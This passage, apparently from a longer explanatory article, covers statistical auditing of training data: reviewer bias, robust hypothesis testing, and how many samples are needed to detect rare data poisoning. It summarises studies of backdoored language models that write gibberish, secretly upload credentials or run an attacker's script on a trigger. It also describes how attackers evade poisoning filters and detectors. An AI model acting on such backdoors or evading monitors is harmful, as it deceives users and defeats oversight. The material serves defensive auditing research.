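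Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what this means for repeated reviews of the same label. In their model, a shared bias is either active or inactive for all reviews of an item. Suppose that without bias, reviewers support a right label 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A bias towards longer answers, for example, might raise support for a wrong label to 80% as well. More reviews then won't help distinguish a right label from a wrong one that benefits from the bias.

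Someone who treats the reviews as independent will still become more and more certain that the wrong label is right, and Yang and colleagues prove that this certainty approaches 100%. Allowing for the bias leaves some doubt, however many reviews there are. For example, if 90% of labels are right to begin with and the bias is active for 20% of items, the chance that a label with 80% support is wrong approaches 2.7% as reviews accumulate.

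Their method, JABER, tracks both possibilities and chooses whether to accept the label, ask for another review, get a new label, send the item to an arbitrator or leave it unresolved. A new label helps only if the bias affects it differently from a review. In one test, the AI reviewers received a background text that gave the wrong publication date for *The Hobbit*. Two successive judgments supported the wrong answer, but JABER still sent the item to the arbitrator, which looked up the date independently and corrected the error.

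The measured gains are modest. On 40 factual claims, JABER made no errors, while a version that assumed independence made one. An order of steps fixed in advance did exactly as well. When Yang and colleagues reduced the penalties for errors and unresolved items, JABER cost 19% more than a simpler version.

They also analyzed LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges. On its adversarial items, later judgments supported right initial choices 68.8% of the time and wrong ones 68.5% of the time, so a supporting judgment is almost no evidence that the initial choice was right. Even if the judgments were independent, it would take more than 600 supporting ones to raise the odds that the choice was right by a factor of 18.

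To estimate a corpus's defect rate, the auditor can treat a panel of reviewers as a single inspector and measure the sensitivity and specificity of its joint verdict on a calibration set. This avoids modeling the correlation between reviewers' errors, but the calibration set needs true labels from a source that doesn't share the panel's biases.

### When a fraction of the readings is corrupt

Sometimes an auditor can't calibrate the inspector, for example because annotators may have bad days or someone may tamper with the records. The auditor may then know only that at most a fraction ε of the inspector's results is corrupt. The corrupt results can take any values. Peter Huber introduced this model in 1965.

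When readings are scores on a continuous scale, a single extreme factor can ruin the likelihood ratio. Huber's remedy is to clip each factor, counting any above an upper limit c″ as c″ and any below a lower limit c′ as c′. The limits depend on ε and on the two distributions under test. Huber showed that the clipped test is the best possible in the worst case, but he didn't explain how to set its thresholds for a chosen false alarm probability.

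Saha and Ramdas solve this by dividing each clipped factor by the largest average it can have when the hypothesis is true and a fraction ε of the readings is corrupt:

$$E_0[\text{clipped factor}]+(c''-c')\,\varepsilon$$

The first term is the average without corruption. The second covers the worst case, in which corruption moves a fraction ε of the probability from the lowest factor to the highest. After the division, the expected value of the running product does not grow, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms at any stopping time. The proof works one reading at a time and allows each corruption to depend on all earlier readings.

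For yes-or-no readings, corruption shifts the observed rates just as distortion did in Pan and colleagues' game, so the method amounts to raising p0 by ε, lowering p1 by ε and running the usual test. The table shows how quickly the number of readings needed grows with ε, based on Wald's approximation with alpha at 5% and beta at 10%.

| Share of corrupt readings (ε) | Observed rates to tell apart | Average items at the lower rate |
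|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% and 3% | 216 |
| 0.25% | 1.25% and 2.75% | 379 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% and 2.5% | 835 |
| 0.9% | 1.9% and 2.1% | about 19,900 |
| 1% | 2% and 2% | no test works |

If corruption can target particular readings, such as those of defective items, a good corpus and a bad one can produce exactly the same readings once ε reaches 1%. In a milder version of Huber's model, corruption affects readings regardless of what they would have been, and this limit rises to about 1.96%.

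Knowing an inspector's sensitivity and specificity is much more useful than knowing only its overall error rate. An inspector with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity gets between 1.2% and 1.6% of readings wrong when the defect rate is between 1% and 3%. An auditor who knew only that error range couldn't tell a 1% defect rate from a 3% one at all, while one who knew the sensitivity and specificity could do so with about twice as many items as a perfect inspector would need.

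Confidence sequences have a similar limit. *Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) proves that with corrupt data an interval can't shrink to a single point, however many readings the auditor collects. For a defect rate, an uncertainty of about ε remains in each direction. The paper's method requires ε as an input, and whether any method could work without it is left open.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that, for samples of a fixed size, an adversary who sees all the readings before choosing a fraction ε to corrupt makes the test no harder, up to a constant factor, than one who must choose before seeing them but corrupts slightly more than ε. Near the limit, though, that small increase in corruption can matter a great deal, as the table shows. They also construct an example in which a test designed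 for slightly too little corruption fails completely, with its two error probabilities adding up to nearly 100% in large samples.

### Poison that passes inspection

An adversary can also make poisoned items that pass inspection, without altering the readings. With a perfect inspector, 500 clean items in a fixed sample gave a 95% upper bound of 0.60%. If the inspector can miss defects, the auditor has to divide that bound by the inspector's sensitivity, which gives 0.75% at a sensitivity of 80%, 3.0% at 20% and 60% at 1%. If the sensitivity could be zero, there is no upper bound below 100%, and checking more items doesn't help.

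*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge caught only about a fifth of the faults in the work of AI agents that handle transactions, even with no adversary trying to fool it. In one setting it flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen correction can't recover the true rate from an observed rate of zero when the judge misses so much. Poisoning is worse because the adversary can test items against the inspector and keep only those that pass. The inspector may then be far less sensitive to a new attack than to the known attacks it was measured on.

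Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* whether any detector could work against every attack. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign. In their model, training items are drawn independently, either all from a clean distribution or all from a mixture in which a fraction γ comes from the attacker's distribution. The two cases are equally likely, and the detector must decide which one produced the data.

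In the paper's main theorem, the detector has the entire training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. Without knowing which attack to expect, it must work for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions that are far apart. If there are infinitely many possible items, no such detector can guarantee an error probability below 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A detector that sees only the trained model has less information, so it can't do better.

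Suppose clean items are spread evenly over an enormous number of possible images, and the attacker draws only from a secret 0.1% of those images. The two distributions are very different, but every image drawn from either looks like an ordinary clean one. As in the birthday problem, the auditor has to wait for repeats, and can notice the difference only when images start to recur.

Pichler and colleagues calculate how large the training set must be before an error probability of 10% is possible, assuming a finite number of possible items. For Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, the minimum is in the tens of records. For Adult, a table of census data, it is at least a billion, and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it is a number with more than 3,600 digits.

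An attacker who knows how a detector works can evade it. In one example with 150 data points in two classes, the detector checks whether the points have the expected distribution along one direction. The attacker replaces about half of them with points that have the opposite label, shifted so that this distribution stays the same. The detector flags nothing, but the poisoned points change how a model trained on them classifies new data.

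The theorem is a worst-case result, meaning that for every detector, some attack on some kind of data defeats it, but that attack may be impractical or harmless to the model. The limit no longer applies if clean and poisoned items can never look the same. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific cases, and they conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data. They prove a similar limit for detectors that judge one item at a time, as an inspector does.

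An auditor can therefore set an upper limit only on the kinds of poison for which the inspector's sensitivity is known to be above some minimum. The audit report should name those kinds and state the inspector's specificity. Specificity is often missing. Pichler and colleagues found that almost all published defences had been tested only on models with a backdoor and gave no false positive rate for clean ones.

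## Can sampling detect poisoning as rare as attacks need it to be?

Even an inspector who never misses poison can recognise only the poisoned items that the auditor draws. Most of the examples so far had defect rates of about 1% or more, but an attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents among hundreds of millions. At rates that low, the main obstacle is drawing even one poisoned document.

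### The rule of three

If a share p of a large corpus is poisoned, n random checks miss all of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to 5%, the auditor needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

checks, because ln 20 is 2.996 and −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. This is the rule of three: check enough items that you would expect three poisoned ones among them. A rate of 1% takes 300 checks and a rate of 0.1% takes 3,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

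Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, adapted the rule to finite collections. He was thinking of elections, where an adversary may have tampered with b of N precincts. His formula for the number of checks is

$$n=N\left(1-e^{-3/b}\right)$$

Rivest calculated how many different items an auditor would get from 3N/b draws, putting each item back after drawing it. He checked by computer that a sample of this many items is enough for N up to 5,000, but he had no proof. There is a short one. If the auditor draws n of the N items, the sample misses any particular bad item with probability 1 − n/N. A missed item takes up one of the unchecked places, so the next bad item is slightly less likely to be missed. The chance of missing all b bad items is therefore at most (1 − n/N)ᵇ, and with Rivest's sample size this bound is e⁻³, or just under 5%.

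If 10 of 400 precincts are bad, the formula gives 104 checks. The exact minimum is 103, and the plain rule of three gives 120.

In the formula, the share of the corpus the auditor must check depends only on b. If the attacker needs the same number of poisoned items however large the corpus is, the number of items the auditor must check grows in proportion to the corpus.

### How many poisoned items an attack needs

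In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more data, up to 260 billion tokens for the largest under the standard recipe. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. The attack succeeds if the finished model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

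The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after a trigger, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

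These backdoors are simple, and some were fragile. Further training on clean data weakened the German backdoor in a pretrained model, and training the model to answer German questions in English almost removed it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading models.

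Later experiments with more complex behaviour needed more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to secretly upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the fine-tuning set, and it usually needed about 1,000. As in the earlier work, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the set.

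Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in pretraining that makes an AI agent download and run the attacker's script. It survived all the clean training that turned the model into an agent. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned (about 500,000 short documents) and a file path containing a company's name as the trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%, and with only 2,500 documents it fell to 1.4% in a single training run. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. With the file-path trigger, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 13.1%.

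At the other extreme, *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold at about 50 examples for a backdoor that makes fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies small add-ons to a model, reports a threshold of 23 examples for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 15 or fewer for a 7-billion-parameter model.

The "near-constant" number is therefore constant only for a given behaviour and way of training. The next table applies Rivest's formula to these counts.

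| Backdoor | Source | Poisoned items | Share of the corpus to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on for a 7-billion-parameter model | *Token-Level Generalization* | 15 | 18% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | *The 'Sure' Trap* | 50 | 5.8% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 250 | 1.2% |
| Secret upload of credentials | Pallakonda and colleagues | 750 | 0.40% |
| Running a script, rarely successful | Hu and colleagues | 2,500 | 0.12% |
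| Running a script, often successful | Hu and colleagues | about 500,000 | 0.0006% |

If 250 items are poisoned, the sample needs to be 1.2% of the dataset. For a fine-tuning set of 10,000 items, that is about 120 checks, which one person can do in a day or two. The largest model in the gibberish experiment would need a pretraining corpus of roughly 200 million documents, if documents average 1,300 tokens. Sampling 1.2% of that corpus takes 2.4 million checks, six times the number of labels that seven volunteers checked in two years for RVL-CDIP.

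A language model could do that many checks. GPT-4o classified three million web pages in the study of toxic content described earlier. But the model would make some errors, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents, the auditor would have to sort through about 24,000 false alarms to find, on average, three poisoned documents.

### Stopping early doesn't help when nothing turns up

If the acceptable poisoning rate is zero, the auditor using Wald's test rejects the corpus at the first poisoned item, because a clean corpus can't produce one and the likelihood ratio becomes infinite. Each clean item multiplies the ratio by 1 − p1. To keep missed detections at 5%, the auditor accepts the corpus when the ratio has fallen to 0.05, which takes about 3/p1 clean items, the same number the rule of three gives.

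No other stopping rule can accept a clean corpus after fewer checks on average without missing poisoning more often. Every item sampled from a clean corpus is clean, so a rule based only on the results always stops after the same number of checks, n. If the first n items drawn from a poisoned corpus also happen to be clean, the auditor sees the same results and has to accept that corpus too. When n is smaller than the fixed sample size, this happens more than 5% of the time. Choosing the stopping point at random doesn't lower the average either, because the shorter audits lose more in detection than the longer ones gain.

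Early stopping saves work when the corpus is poisoned. With 250 poisoned documents among 200 million, the first one turns up after about 800,000 checks on average. The auditor stops at 2.4 million checks even if it has found none, so the average audit takes about 760,000 checks, less than a third of the full sample.

Tolerating a little poison makes acceptance slower. If the auditor accepts up to 50 poisoned documents but not 250, the two rates the test must distinguish are closer together, so acceptance takes about three million clean checks instead of 2.4 million.

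### Mass injection is easier to find

An attacker who spreads poison widely is much more exposed. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied attackers who post comments on other people's websites and wait for a crawler to collect them. They multiplied three estimates:

- 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages had a comment section;
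- 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text;
- 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the filters for language and quality.

The product is 0.13%. The simulation replaced comments in saved copies of pages to avoid poisoning real websites, and it used the filters of only one open corpus.

An attempt to poison one random page has a 0.13% chance of success, so the poisoned share of the crawl would reach 0.13% only if the attacker tried every page. By the rule of three, about 2,300 random checks would reveal poison at that rate. The share of the finished corpus could be higher, because the filters also remove most of the clean pages. But an attacker who wants just 250 poisoned documents needs to try only about 190,000 pages, and the auditor then needs 2.4 million checks again.

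The auditor must also recognise that the comments were planted. In the experiments of Graf and colleagues, the poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. An auditor would take such a comment for an ordinary opinion, and three similar opinions in 2,300 pages would hardly look like a campaign. Searching the whole corpus for the same claim repeated on unrelated sites would be more likely to expose the poisoning.

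### Setting the unacceptable rate from a count

Auditors often choose a round percentage for the unacceptable rate p1. This works for label errors, which do harm roughly in proportion to their share, but not for backdoors. The earlier test of 1% against 3% accepts a corpus after 111 clean items. If 250 of 200 million documents are poisoned, the chance of drawing at least one in 111 checks is about 1 in 7,200. Sampling a fixed percentage has a similar weakness, since Rivest showed that checking 1% of a collection is enough only if it contains at least 300 bad items.

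He first calculated how many precincts an adversary would have to tamper with. Suppose the winner of an election led by 1% of the vote, and no one would dare to alter more than 20% of the votes in a precinct. Moving those votes from one candidate to the other changes the margin there by 40 percentage points, so an adversary must tamper with 2.5% of precincts of equal size to reverse the result. With 400 precincts, b = 10.

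For a training corpus, the auditor can set p1 by dividing the smallest number of poisoned documents known to produce the behaviour by N. A somewhat lower number is sensible, since attackers may find poison that works with fewer documents. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents worked and 100 didn't, so the threshold lies between them. A cautious auditor could set b at 100, which means checking 3% of the corpus.

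If the auditor can't check that many items, they can instead calculate how much poisoning a smaller sample would rule out. After n clean checks in a dataset of N items, the 95% upper bound on the number of poisoned items is about 3N/n. For 10,000 checks of 200 million documents, this is 60,000. The audit would then rule out a mass campaign, but it would provide almost no evidence about an attack that uses 250 documents.

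### Sampling by source

Dividing the corpus by supplier doesn't by itself reduce the number of checks. Suppose 20,000 suppliers each deliver 10,000 documents, and one of them may have planted 250 poisoned ones. Finding them takes 120 checks per supplier, or 2.4 million in total.

Dividing the corpus by source helps if the auditor has good reason to trust most of the sources. If 3.4% of a corpus of 200 million documents comes from pages with comment sections, an auditor worried only about planted comments can sample from those 6.8 million pages. Finding one of 250 poisoned pages then takes about 81,000 checks. If the auditor is worried only about one contractor who supplied 10,000 examples, 120 checks of those examples are enough. The guarantee covers only the sources sampled, so an auditor who isn't sure of the others should sample some documents from them too, as in weighted sampling.

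Knowing the source can also make checking unnecessary. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before the text enters the corpus, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or comparing snapshots of a page to see what visitors have added.

### Searching every item

A program that scores every item doesn't depend on a random sample happening to include poisoned ones. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested several such programs on an attack that mislabels 1,500 of the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10 without altering the images. A model trained on this data classifies trucks as deer 99.7% of the time when a faint wave pattern covers the image.

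With 3% of the labels here wrong, an auditor who checked just 100 photographs at random would find about three mislabelled ones, but couldn't tell whether an attacker or a careless annotator was responsible.

The best program used an image model trained without the labels. It averaged the features of all photographs with the same label and flagged any photograph whose features were closer to another label's average. After Dey and Islam deleted the 2,981 flagged images and retrained, the attack worked on 0.2% of trucks. On three other pairs of classes, such as dogs and cats, about 24% of the attack remained. Older methods search the features of a model trained on the poisoned labels, which has already learned to fit them. One of these, SPECTRE, had to delete 10,000 images to bring the truck attack down to 1%.

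The search adds about 8% to the computation needed for one training run, but it is easy to evade. When the attacker used the program's own scores to choose dog and cat photographs, the search found only 1.4% of the wrong labels. A cruder check, which compares each label with those of similar images, found 58.5% of them. The image model was already good at recognising the kinds of objects in CIFAR-10, and might do worse on medical scans.

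Results for other filters vary widely. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images paired with text, on average caught 98.4% of the poison and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean items across 19 poisoned datasets, while three older filters caught between 7% and 47% of the poison. For text, a common filter removes passages to which a language model assigns low probability. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), this caught at most 2.8% of the poison with false positives limited to 5%, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. *GradSentry* (2026) instead examines how each example would change the model, but it was tested only on fine-tuning.

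### Testing the trained model

The test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* compares a model trained on suspect data with one trained on data known to be clean. It flags an input if no label is plausible according to both models. The paper proves that any attack that meets its definition of effective causes such a disagreement.

The test's measured error rates are close to those of the best earlier method. Its miss rate for poisoned images was 0.5 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 points higher on a collection of traffic signs. For a subtler attack that makes tiny changes to images and leaves their labels correct, the test missed 9% of poisoned images and had a 3% false alarm rate.

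To use this test, the auditor needs a clean version of the dataset and some inputs that contain the trigger. The test could suit a company that suspects someone has altered a dataset it once trusted. But nobody has a clean version of a web crawl, and the auditor doesn't know the trigger before an attack.

Ordinary tests of the model are little help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on standard tasks and almost never ran the script without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026) benchmarks methods that try to recover the trigger from the model alone when the training data is no longer available. Another option is to monitor the model's actions in use. A monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues caught every secret upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions, but all the uploads used the same command, so it may do worse against uploads that use other commands.

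### Checking what a filter leaves behind

A random sample of the items a filter keeps can show whether the filter failed badly. In the attack on dogs and cats, the filter caught 67.7% of the wrong labels, which left about 485 among 47,272 images. By Rivest's formula, about 290 random checks would find at least one of them with 95% probability. For trucks and deer, where about 130 wrong labels remained, the same probability would require about 1,070 checks.

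In a corpus of 200 million documents, such a sample can't rule out 250 survivors. But a good filter forces the attacker to plant many more documents, and sampling can detect those. Suppose the auditor hides 300 examples of known attacks in the corpus and the filter catches them all. By the rule of three, the filter misses at most 1% of such items, with 95% confidence. At a 1% miss rate, an attacker would have to plant about 25,000 documents to get 250 past the filter, which would flag the other 24,750.

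If the filter also flags 5.4% of the clean documents, the poison makes up about 0.23% of the flagged documents. The auditor can then find at least one poisoned document by checking about 1,300 random flagged documents, instead of 2.4 million from the whole corpus. Each of the two steps has a 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is 90%.

This calculation fails if the attacker has already tested the poison against the filter. Then 250 documents are enough again, and the filter will flag none of them.
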